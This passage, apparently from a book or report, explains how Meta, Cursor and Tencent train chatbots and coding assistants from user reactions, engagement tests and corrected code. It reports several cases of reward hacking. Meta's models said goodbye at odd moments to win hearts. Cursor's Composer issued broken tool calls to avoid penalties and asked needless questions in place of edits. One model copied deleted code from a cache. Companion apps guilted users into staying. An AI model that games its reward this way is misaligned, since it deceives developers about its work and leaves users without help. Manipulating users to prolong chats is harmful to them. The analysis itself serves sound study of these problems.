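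Odds are the chance of returning divided by the chance of not returning. If 40% of new users return, the odds are 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67. Multiplying by 1.08 gives 0.72, a 41.9% chance. At that rate, ten extra hearts per hundred responses would go with an increase of about two percentage points, and hardly anybody gives that many. The link may also reflect who gives hearts, since people who already like chatbots will probably both react warmly and come back. It doesn't show that a model that gets more hearts will keep more users, and for their later live test the researchers report hearts, not return visits.

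Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart, whereas about 2% of BlenderBot 3's had received a thumbs-up. Han's team built a training set of a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts. The traffic needed to supply those is

100,000 hearts ÷ 0.001 hearts per message = 100,000,000 messages

Meta can collect 100,000 hearts. A developer with 50,000 users, each receiving ten messages a day, would need 200 days if users gave a heart to one message in a thousand, or 500 a day. By then, many of the hearts would be for responses from an outdated model.

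### Predicting who will send a heart

The researchers used these examples to train a reward model, which they call P[Love], from the smaller Llama 3 8B. It reads up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt and the response, and estimates the probability *p* that the user will give the response a heart. The penalty in training follows the same rule as for preference pairs:

−log *p* if the user gave a heart, and −log(1 − *p*) if not

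This method treats the lack of a reaction as a negative rating, although nearly all responses get no reaction, including ones that users were happy with. Suppose warm replies earn two hearts per thousand and curt replies earn one. Then 998 of every 1,000 warm replies and 999 of every 1,000 curt ones carry the same label, so only a very large sample can reveal the difference. This is another reason the method suits a company with Meta's traffic.

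Users also give hearts to single responses, without comparing them with alternatives. A preference pair holds the prompt constant, but a heart might be a reaction to the response, the topic or something earlier in the conversation. To test how much this matters, Han's team took a public set of preference pairs from Anthropic, kept one response at random from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single responses was only 3% less accurate at picking the better of two responses than one trained on the pairs, and the gap shrank with more data. This shows that a reward model can learn without pairs, but the labels came from people who had seen both responses, so the experiment doesn't establish that hearts are as reliable as annotators' comparisons.

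On conversations from after the training period, P[Love] scored a response that had received a heart above one that hadn't about 85% of the time. It was poor at telling true statements from false ones, so the researchers expected it to improve only tone and style. It also gave low scores to justified refusals, because people seldom send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. The team tried to filter such cases out of the training data, but this made little difference.

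P[Love] was much better at predicting how a whole model would do. The researchers had ten earlier versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts, then compared each version's average P[Love] score with the change in hearts when Meta had tested it on users. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Meta can therefore predict fairly well before release whether a new version will earn fewer hearts. However, ten versions is a small sample, and none had been trained to raise its P[Love] score. A model trained to do so may learn to score well without pleasing users.

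### Gains in hearts, losses elsewhere

Hearts were only one of three rewards. Han and colleagues also used a helpfulness reward model trained on annotators' preference pairs, and a safety reward model trained on expert annotators' judgements of harmful responses. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. For each prompt, the policy wrote four responses and training moved it towards the one with the highest score, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. The researchers trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts:

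| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Harmless requests refused | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
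| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The change in hearts comes from an A/B test in which Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions. Each version answered at least a million prompts. The baseline earned about 1,000 hearts per million responses, the moderate version about 1,097, and the aggressive version about 1,280. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version's gain runs from about 0.7% to 19%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many. The evidence for the aggressive version's gain is much stronger.

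Heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The responses stayed about the same length but became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, as one would expect from a reward model that mainly detects tone.

The researchers describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, but these percentages mean little because only differences between scores are meaningful on this scale. The Bradley-Terry formula converts those differences into preference rates, which are easier to interpret. If the gap of 0.25 between the baseline and the aggressive version were the same for every prompt, an annotator would prefer the baseline's response about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the gap of 0.07 gives about 52%, which few users would notice. Safety violations rose by about an eighth in both versions. Han and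 colleagues say their method maintains helpfulness and safety while producing up to 28% more hearts, but the version that earned 28% more hearts was less helpful than the baseline and had more safety violations.

The strangest result was that the versions trained on hearts learned to say goodbye when it made no sense. Users often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. When one user greeted the moderate version, it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye repeatedly. These farewells are an example of reward hacking, because the model raised its score by copying something that accompanies satisfaction rather than by satisfying users. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up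 questions as the baseline.

The researchers found no repetitive goodbyes in the moderate version and considered it a healthy balance. But its use of "bye" had nearly tripled, so the problem had begun to appear even with a third of the weight that the aggressive version gave to hearts. They suggest that it might be better to count hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high. The value of a heart would then depend even more on annotators' judgements.

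Hearts did not replace paid work in this system. Both of the other reward models relied on annotators' judgements, and they had a combined weight of 1.0. Meta learned from the hearts how much users liked the chatbot's manner, which it had not hired its annotators to judge.

### One cycle of CharacterFlywheel

Being liked matters more for Meta's other system, which lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters between January 2024 and April 2025, starting from Llama 3.1. Seven versions came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight came after it.

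Each version went through a similar cycle. Suppose somebody has created a character who is a retired lighthouse keeper, speaks plainly and never uses slang. A user tells him that she has failed her driving test.

Her conversation is one of millions, far more than Meta could annotate. Filters first remove conversations that raise privacy or safety problems. A program then turns the rest into embeddings, groups similar ones and discards near-duplicates, so a thousand chats about failed driving tests might become a handful. Finally, Meta balances the sample so that at least 10% of it is opening exchanges, because first impressions matter, and no character accounts for more than 3%. Meta also controls for language, region, conversation length and the user's goal.

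An annotator reads the selected conversation, along with the keeper's description and one or more possible replies. The annotator might choose the more engaging of two replies, answer questions about their quality or rewrite a poor one. The annotator is always asked whether the reply refuses a harmless request and whether it repeats a stock phrase. In another kind of task, annotators talk to the character themselves and judge each reply as it comes. Some test whether the character keeps to its description, for instance by trying to get the keeper to use slang. Meta discards pairs of replies that differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model doesn't simply learn to score replies higher for being long or containing emojis.

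Meta trains its main reward models on annotators' choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula. One model scores each reply separately, and its scores guide training. Another compares two replies and picks the better one, which gives Meta a partly independent check. Smaller models trained on user behaviour predict reactions such as a thumbs-up.

Next comes rejection sampling. The system picks the most suitable model from a pool of candidates, which writes *k* replies to the news about the driving test. The reward model *r* then selects

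*y** = the reply with the highest *r*(*x*, *y*), kept only if *r*(*x*, *y**) ≥ τ

where *x* is the conversation and τ is a minimum score. If the replies score 0.4, 1.1 and 1.9 and the minimum is 1.5, the last one becomes an example for supervised fine-tuning. If the best had scored only 1.2, the system would have added nothing. Meta rebuilds this set for every version from recent traffic, then uses a small amount of direct preference optimisation to fix urgent problems with safety or style.

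In the last stage of training, reinforcement learning, the model writes new replies and learns from their scores. Meta concentrates on prompts where the scores vary widely, since a prompt that always gets equally good replies has little to teach. It had tried choosing the prompts with the lowest average scores, but long conversations tended to score low whatever their quality, and the sample ended up with four times too many role-play and romantic chats. Leaving out a correction for computing on many machines, the method Meta settled on maximises

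min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*) − β KL

*A* measures how much better a reply is than the others to the same prompt, and ρ is the reply's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function stops ρ from counting beyond the limits set by ε. If ε is 0.2 and a reply is better than average, raising its probability by more than 20% in one update doesn't improve the objective any further. The last term penalises the model for moving away from a slowly changing average of its earlier versions.

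A new version must then pass automatic tests and a safety review before Meta compares it with the current one in a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic on each side. Two results matter most:

- Engagement breadth is the share of days on which a user was active, averaged over everyone in the group.
- Engagement depth is the total amount of activity, such as messages sent, divided by the number of users who were active at all.

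Depth can be misleading by itself. Suppose the current model has 50 users who send 40 messages each and 50 who send 10, an average of 25. If a new model drives away half of the light users and changes nothing else, depth rises by 20%, to an average of 30, although nobody sends more messages. Breadth would fall because 25 users left, so a version needs to do well on both.

### Fifteen versions and one failure

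Before the launch, annotators compared the model with GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. They preferred Meta's version 3 in 37.4% of comparisons and version 7 in 46.2%. After the launch, A/B tests against the previous version gave these results, shown with the share of comparisons in which the reward model preferred the new version's replies:

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward model, users' prompts | Reward model, internal prompts |
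|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

If users of the old model had been active two days a week and sent 50 messages, the largest gains would raise these to about 2.2 days and 60 messages. Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth. By their figures, only versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 had gains on both measures clearly larger than chance would explain, and version 8 showed no reliable change on either.

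Some of these gains came from pictures rather than better conversation. Version 9 let users ask characters for pictures, which alone raised breadth by 1.7%, as much as the whole version did. In version 10, characters began sending pictures unasked, which the researchers call the main source of that version's improvement.

Version 12 had the best reward model results yet, winning on 70.7% of users' prompts, but people who used it became less active. On prompts from Meta's internal testers, the same kind of comparison favoured the old version. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had fitted the model too closely to the reward model's scores on users' conversations, leading it to produce replies that the reward model could no longer score well. They decided that win rates should stay below 65%, ideally around 60%.

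There is little evidence for that limit. Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it on users' prompts, and version 14 had the largest gain in breadth. Version 12 stands out for its 27-point gap between users' and internal prompts, compared with 11 points for version 14. A large gap may well be a better warning than a high score, but a single failure isn't enough to establish this.

In the most direct test of whether fresh user data help, Meta trained two copies of the same starting model, one with prompts from its latest version's traffic and the other with prompts from older versions' traffic. The recent prompts gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Users contributed conversations rather than judgements, much as OpenAI's customers had supplied prompts for InstructGPT. A company can't easily buy such conversations, because paid annotators would have to imitate what millions of people are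 talking about that month.

A drawback of recent logs is that they contain the chatbot's own bad habits. In one experiment, researchers hid emojis from the reward model so that it couldn't reward them. The policy's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps, because it copied the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Meta therefore has to clean the prompts as well as check the rewards.

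### Why annotators remained the main source of reward

Nie and colleagues tried five user signals: whether the user wrote again within ten minutes, gave a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or wrote a comment. They kept only the predictions of another message and of a thumbs-up, and used them only to help rank replies in rejection sampling. The main reward came from annotators because the user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering, while Meta could control which conversations annotators saw, what they were asked and how consistently they answered.

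In a small study, both predictions largely agreed with the annotators' reward model about which versions were better. But Nie and colleagues found four biases that a model could exploit if reinforcement learning rewarded it for predicted reactions.

Users tend to give feedback late in a conversation. If the model asks which part of a driving test went wrong, the user answers without rating the question, then gives a thumbs-up to the long answer that follows. A reward model trained on these ratings learns to favor long answers over questions, even though the question may have made the advice useful.

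Users also react at the end of a conversation, when people thank each other and say good night. These reactions favour flattery and pleasantries, the same pattern that produced the farewells in Han's experiment. Nie and colleagues connect this pattern with the sycophancy OpenAI found in ChatGPT after an update to GPT-4o.

The share of positive ratings differs greatly between uses. Suppose 90% of ratings are positive in romantic role-play, but only 60% are for generated pictures. A reward model can then predict ratings quite well by detecting romance, without measuring the quality of a reply. Training a chatbot with that reward model might make a role-play character flirt with a user who wanted to talk about her driving test.

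Finally, the mood of the conversation affects the ratings. A user who has been enjoying herself for twenty minutes may give a thumbs-up to a dull reply. The reward model then learns to rely on signs of enjoyment in earlier turns, which are weak evidence of the quality of the reply it is scoring.

Annotators avoid much of this because Meta shows them two replies to the same conversation, so the use, the mood and the point in the chat cannot explain why one is better. Annotators can also credit a good clarifying question, which users forget to do. However, they have to judge what would engage somebody else, and the A/B test checks whether they judged correctly.

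The two Meta teams therefore reached different conclusions about rewarding a model for predicted reactions. Han and colleagues did so but kept the weight low to limit the damage, while Nie's team considered it too risky. But in both systems most of the reward came from annotators, and users' reactions were most useful as a forecast or a secondary score.

User behaviour still strongly influenced CharacterFlywheel through the A/B tests. Nie's team changed its reinforcement learning method partly because the new one increased breadth by 1.5% in one of these tests. A company that never trains on thumbs-up ratings can still shape its model around user behaviour by keeping the changes that make people more active.

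### Why old annotations wear out

One might hope that annotators could teach a reward model what makes a good companion once and for all, and that users' conversations would supply the rest. CharacterFlywheel suggests otherwise. Annotations arrived in batches, and Nie and colleagues tested reward models from different dates on the batch of December 2024:

| Newest annotations in training | Accuracy on December's complete conversations | Accuracy on December's live chats |
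|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 57.5% | 51.3% |
| October 2024 | 55.5% | 52.1% |
| November 2024 | 61.9% | 54.6% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% | 66.9% |

Annotators judged the last reply in a finished log for complete conversations, and talked to the character themselves for live chats. Six weeks later, the November model's accuracy on live chats was 0.546, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Adding December's annotations raised it to 0.669. That may be close to the best possible result, since InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

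Nie and colleagues kept their annotation guidelines as constant as possible, so new instructions are unlikely to explain most of the decline. Because the chatbot kept changing, each reward model soon had to compare replies unlike those it was trained on. Users and the product changed too. Earlier annotations kept some of their value, since newer reward models remained as accurate as before on older batches. But adding new batches barely improved accuracy on old ones, which suggests that each batch contained preferences the others did not.

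A count of labels per model can miss some of the demand for paid work. When a company trains a new version on recent conversations, that version produces unfamiliar replies, and people have to judge them before the reward model can be trusted again. Training new versions more often therefore requires new annotations more often. Live chats, where old reward models did worst, also take more work to annotate because the annotator has to hold a conversation and judge it at the same time.

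Meta could save some money by collecting fewer judgements per training example. In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair of replies. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen judgement per pair agreed with the unanimous verdicts 71.0% of the time, compared with 70.9% for one trained only on unanimous verdicts, so paying three people for every training example would have gained nothing. Meta did need all three judgements to measure progress, because a trained model looked hardly better than an untrained one when tested against single judgements. The researchers warn that factual questions may need stricter agreement than questions of taste.

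Meta often used user data to decide where to spend its annotation budget. For example, logs showed that the characters often answered in English when people wrote to them in Hindi. The team built training examples from these failures. It also collected extra preference pairs, because the reward model scored English replies higher and would have kept rewarding the wrong language without new judgements. On a difficult test set, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%.

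### Whether engagement is a defensible target

Nie and colleagues make engagement their explicit goal. They argue that the tests that guide other models are of little use for social chat, which has no correct answers. Whether a character is good company is up to the user, and an A/B test at least records what real users do. Nie and colleagues also show that engagement can rise without ruining other qualities. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, and refusals of harmless requests from users fell from 48.8% in version 9 to 20.4% in version 15.

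Annotators were flagging both kinds of failure throughout, so engagement alone did not produce these improvements. Some other abilities got worse. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model the researchers used as a baseline. Weaker mathematics matters little when a model is playing a character such as a lighthouse keeper. More seriously, none of the published results show whether talking to the characters more left people better off.

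OpenAI has publicly rejected part of this approach. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it states that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But it does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which is much closer to what Meta calls breadth than to what it calls depth. A user who gets a good answer in two minutes and comes back the next day counts fully towards breadth but adds little to depth.

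Depth is the harder of the two to defend, because people can stay in a conversation without enjoying it. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play users of popular companion apps and say goodbye 1,200 times. In 37% of cases, the app's reply pressured or enticed the user to stay, for instance through guilt or a hint that there was more to tell. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Anger and curiosity explained the effect, not enjoyment. People also said they were more likely to stop using the app, so a company running a short test could count the extra messages as a success and miss any later loss of users.

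The model trained on heart reactions learned to end conversations too soon, whereas these apps tried to prolong them. The study doesn't establish whether designers wrote the replies that did this or training produced them. Either way, a reward for getting another message within ten minutes would favour such replies, which is a good reason for Meta not to train directly on that signal. Nie and colleagues do not report this behaviour in their own characters.

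Return visits are a better measure, but they can also mislead. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of Llama 3.1 70B every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the model's replies more or less relationship-seeking by adding a set of numbers to its internal activity. In the first session, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Yet people who talked to the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and were keener to seek AI companionship in future.

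The warmer versions brought no detectable benefit to emotional or social health, though the experiment did not find that they damaged people's health either. About 23% of all participants came to like their AI less while missing it more, and the researchers estimate that warmth produced one additional case of this for every 23 people. A seven-day test would have ended after the fifth session, when the warmer versions still had most of their appeal. Participants talked for five to ten minutes on a schedule, so the experiment can't show what happens to people who choose to talk for hours. But it does show that people can enjoy the conversations less while wanting more to come back.

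This makes engagement reasonable evidence that adults find a character entertaining, but a weak main measure of success for one that gives advice or comfort. For children, some American states have begun to set legal limits. An Oregon law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop AI companions from giving minors rewards or affirmations to maximise the time they spend, or from trying to make them feel guilty for leaving, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Washington's law, which takes effect on the same day, bans manipulative engagement techniques. OPB's *Washington passes new AI laws to crack down on misinformation, protect minors* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that pressures a minor to keep information from their parents.

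These laws cover what a chatbot does to a young user, not the score a company uses to train it. A company could still train for engagement, but it would have to check whether the model had learned a forbidden way of increasing it. Oregon's rule on rewards also depends on their purpose, so a company's records of what it trained for might become evidence. Users can sue under both laws.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose instead that every provider offer at least one mode designed for users' long-term well-being, judged by outcomes such as less regret and progress towards the user's own goals. To avoid paternalism, people would choose this mode themselves, decide whether they wanted an assistant that obeys them, thinks with them or challenges them, and remain free to overrule it. The assistant might then tell the woman who failed her driving test that she needs more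 practice. She may not react with a heart, but the advice could help her pass.

Such outcomes are hard to use because they appear weeks later and have many causes. If she passes in the spring, the reason might be the chatbot, her instructor or an easier route, and the logs won't show which unless somebody asks her. Anderson and colleagues accept that this is why companies rely on plentiful, immediate signals instead. To act on their proposal, a company would need to survey enough people afterwards to separate the chatbot's effect from other causes, and it would probably have to pay many of them to reply.

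## Updating coding assistants from accepted, rejected and corrected work

The maker of a coding assistant often learns within minutes whether its answer was useful, because the programmer keeps or discards it in the same editor. When the assistant suggests the next line of code, programmers either accept it with the Tab key or type something else. The editor can also record whether they rewrite part of a line after accepting it. If the code later fails, they may paste the error message into the assistant's chat.

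Such signals are far more common than hearts, which Meta's users gave to about one message in a thousand. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents, assistants that can read files, edit code and run commands on their own. Developers kept about 59% of the agents' code in the versions they saved to their projects. In sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work in about half of all turns. These developers chose to publish their sessions, so they may not be typical.

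Cursor, which makes a code editor of the same name, has used these signals to update two models several times a day. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). The code behind the signals often belongs to the user's employer, and The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* shows that the purchase raised worries about where that code might go.

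### Deciding when to show a suggestion

Cursor's Tab model tries to predict a programmer's next edit whenever she types a character or moves the cursor. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Often it should show nothing, because a wrong suggestion is distracting and it may not be possible to tell from the code so far what she plans to do.

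An older solution is to add a second, smaller model that predicts whether the user will accept a suggestion and hides the unpromising ones. In 2022, GitHub Copilot had a filter that scored each suggestion using 11 factors, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid those scoring below 15%. In *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) tested similar filters in JetBrains editors, whose users accepted about 31% of the suggestions they saw. The filters raised the acceptance rate by 33–48%, depending on the language, but the share of code that came from suggestions fell by 10–14%. The test groups were small and none of these falls was statistically significant, but the share fell in all three languages.

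A higher acceptance rate can mean that the assistant attempts less. A company could raise the rate by suggesting little except closing brackets. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used data from 535 programmers to build a filter that hides some of Copilot's suggestions, and warned that rewarding acceptance could lower the quality of the suggestions shown. Filters also distort the data used to train later filters, because programmers cannot accept a suggestion they never see. To collect unbiased training data, JetBrains had to turn its filters off for some users.

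Cursor changed the Tab model itself instead of adding a filter. It used a policy gradient method, which makes well-rewarded actions more likely, much as Chen and colleagues did with users' replies. The direction of each update is

average of *R* × ∇ log π(action | code)

where *R* is the reward and, as before, ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would make the action more likely.

Jackson and colleagues illustrate the reward with a simple scheme. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the average reward for showing it is

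0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only if *p* is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, so training makes the model more likely to show it. One with a 10% chance averages −0.15, so the model learns to show nothing. For a different threshold *t*, a designer can set the rewards at 1 − *t* for acceptance and −*t* for rejection. Copilot's 15% threshold would correspond to 0.85 and −0.15. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on a suggestion's size, which should discourage the model from suggesting closing brackets.

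The update must average over actions chosen by the model now being trained, so the method needs data from that model, known as on-policy data. If last week's model suggested a loop in the rental function and today's would suggest a library call, a rejection of the loop is little evidence about the library call. Each update changes the model and makes the existing data slightly outdated. Cursor therefore releases the new version to users and collects fresh reactions before the next update. This takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which at 400 million requests a day is roughly 25 to 33 million requests per update.

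The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If users had accepted 30 of 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of 79 from the new one and reject 49 instead of 70. The gain is mainly fewer distractions, which helps users concentrate but doesn't show that the model writes better code.

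Paid annotators would have struggled to provide the training signal that user data provided here, because an annotator who sees half a function can judge whether a suggested line would work, but not whether the programmer was about to write it.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar method for Composer, the model behind its coding agent. If the programmer asked Composer to add a weekend discount to the rental price, it would search the project, edit several files and run the tests. Developers usually train such agents on simulated tasks, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than a user. Training on real sessions avoids the errors that a simulated user would introduce.

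One cycle takes about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version and converts their reactions into rewards.
2. It calculates how to change the model's weights and applies the changes.
3. It runs the new version through a set of tests to check that nothing important has got worse.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users, and the next cycle begins.

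Fast updates keep the data on-policy or nearly so. Even then, the rewards are so noisy that each update needs a very large batch of sessions. Training on older data would also be more likely to reinforce a behavior past the point where it helps.

In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe how Cursor judges an agent's work in live experiments. One measure is the share of the agent's changes that remain in the user's code after fixed periods of time. Another uses a language model to judge from the user's next message whether they were satisfied. A user who moves on to the next feature probably was, while one who pastes in an error report probably wasn't.

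Jackson and colleagues report these results from A/B tests of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay | −10.3% |

These improvements are modest, and Cursor gives neither the starting levels nor the margins of error. If the changes are relative and about 59% of edits lasted before, as in Baumann's sessions, just under 61% would last now. But a company that can release several versions a day needs only a small improvement from each, as long as the gains add up.

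### How Composer avoided bad rewards

Composer twice learned to improve its reward without doing better work. The first case involved tool calls, the commands an agent issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor's system discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and never received the negative reward for failing.

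Broken calls were the only kind of action that never brought Composer a penalty. On hard tasks, most of its other actions led to failure, so training made them less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to one, broken calls became more likely, even though nothing rewarded them. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as failures.

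The other case was harder to spot because asking questions is often desirable. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of attempting a risky edit. If a programmer requests a weekend discount, asking whether Friday evening counts is sensible, but asking whether she is sure she wants a discount is much less useful. Because of a quirk in the reward, asking another question never became worse than making an edit, and the share of responses in which Composer edited code began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and adjusted the reward function until the rate stabilised, but it has not published the new formula.

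Tab's reward has the same feature, since showing nothing always earns zero. This is harmless for Tab because the programmer just keeps typing, but a user who asks an agent for a discount and gets a question back still doesn't have the discount.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with live users than in simulations, but also harder to get away with, because people who need working code will complain. This is plausible for a fault that users would notice, such as a missing discount, but less convincing for faults they wouldn't. Cursor discovered even the excess of questions because it was tracking how often Composer edited code. Chatbots can also exploit users' reactions, as Meta's did with its farewells, but their developers have no equally simple way to count work left undone.

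### What simulated tasks still supply

Composer had learned most of its skills before any user gave it feedback. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company started with Kimi K2.5, an open model of about a trillion weights made by the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor continued pretraining it on a large body of text, mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on simulated tasks. Each task ran on a virtual machine with the same tools as a real Cursor session. Cursor rewarded code that was correct, concise and well constructed, and added rewards and penalties for habits such as leaving to-do items unfinished.

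Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor engineers' own work, versus 44.2% for Composer 1.5 and 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. These scores can't be compared directly with the A/B results, but they suggest that pretraining and simulation contribute much more to Composer's ability than live feedback does.

Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, described two problems with live training on Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. It is inefficient, because expensive processors stand idle while the company waits for users to react. It also can't turn a bad model into a good one, since people won't use a bad model long enough to teach it anything. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied part of the computing system, added that in simulation a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times. If half of the attempts pass, training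 can favour what the successful ones did. With a real user, the model gets only one attempt, and if it fails, the cause might be a poor decision by the model or an impossible request.

Dzhulgakov called live training the "cherry on top". It helps most with things that simulations represent badly, such as how much an impatient user wants to read. It has done less to reduce the need for coding tasks that come with reliable tests. Some developers pay specialist companies to build these tasks, but Cassano says Cursor makes its own, partly from public projects on GitHub.

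Computers can also generate tasks. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, according to *Introducing Composer 2.5*. In one type, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model in training has to rebuild the feature so that the program's original tests pass. These tasks need no users or annotators, but they rely on the people who wrote the program and its tests. They also allow their own form of reward hacking. In one case, the model recovered part of a deleted function from a leftover cache file instead of working it out.

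### Echo and the code users leave behind

Accepting or rejecting a suggestion doesn't show what the right code would have been. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, describe a system at the Chinese company Tencent that learns from what the programmer finally wrote. Suppose the assistant suggests this line for the rental function:

`return hours * 4`

The programmer changes it to use the firm's current rate and round the result:

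`return round(hours * HOURLY_RATE, 2)`

Echo records the code immediately before and after the cursor at the time of a suggestion, then tracks the text between those two passages. When the programmer moves to another file or changes either passage, Echo treats the text between them as the final version.

By then she may have written three more functions in the same gap, so another language model cuts the text down to the part that would have been a useful suggestion at the time. Further checks remove broken code, passwords and personal information. For every ten examples with code, the system also keeps one where the right answer was to suggest nothing, because a higher share made the model too reluctant to make suggestions. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to produce her line from the surrounding code.

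Tencent trained a model with 6.7 billion weights on 50,000 such examples, from a service with over 10,000 daily users. They made about 2.7 million requests a day, less than 1% of Tab's traffic. A corrected line carries much more information than a yes or no, so a smaller company can learn from fewer of them. These are the results for Tencent's own developers over five months, and for outside users:

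| | Suggestions accepted, before | After | Share of code written by AI, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent's developers | 25.7% | 35.7% | 35.2% | 38.3% |
| Outside users | 25.0% | 37.6% | 36.1% | 40.6% |

The improvement for outside users is good evidence that the model had not just learned the habits of Tencent's staff. But acceptance among those staff rose by 39% in relative terms, while the share of code written by AI rose by only 9%. If the new model had offered as many suggestions of the same length, that share should have risen much more. It probably made fewer or shorter suggestions, as Tab and the JetBrains filters did, though here the AI's contribution grew.

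Echo comes closer than Tab to replacing annotators, because companies pay annotators to correct model output. The programmer knows the firm's rates and has to work with the result, so her correction may well be better than an outsider's. Her employer pays for it, not the AI company. Dong and colleagues compared Echo with a model trained on existing human data, but did not test what 50,000 new corrections from paid experts would have achieved.

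Users' final code can also be a poor example. A programmer in a hurry may type in a fixed price to make a demonstration work, and Echo could teach the model to do the same. If she accepts a bad suggestion without reading it, the model is next trained to repeat its mistake. Dong and colleagues acknowledge the problem of quick fixes and say the system will need better ways to judge quality.

### When an agent works for hours

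These methods rely on quick reactions, which become rarer as agents take on longer tasks. In March 2026, Composer's users usually responded within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expected agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours. Feedback would then be less frequent but "crisper", because the user would be judging a finished piece of work. For example, the user could report whether the rental system now handles discounts correctly, which is more useful than knowing whether one line looks right.

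A five-hour cycle is too short for such tasks. An agent that starts an eight-hour job just after a release will still be working when the next version replaces it, so the user's judgment will arrive too late to be on-policy. Cassano expects Cursor to lengthen the cycle again for this reason. A programmer who used to make a hundred small decisions a day might also give only two or three judgments, so the company would need far more users, or more time, to collect as many.

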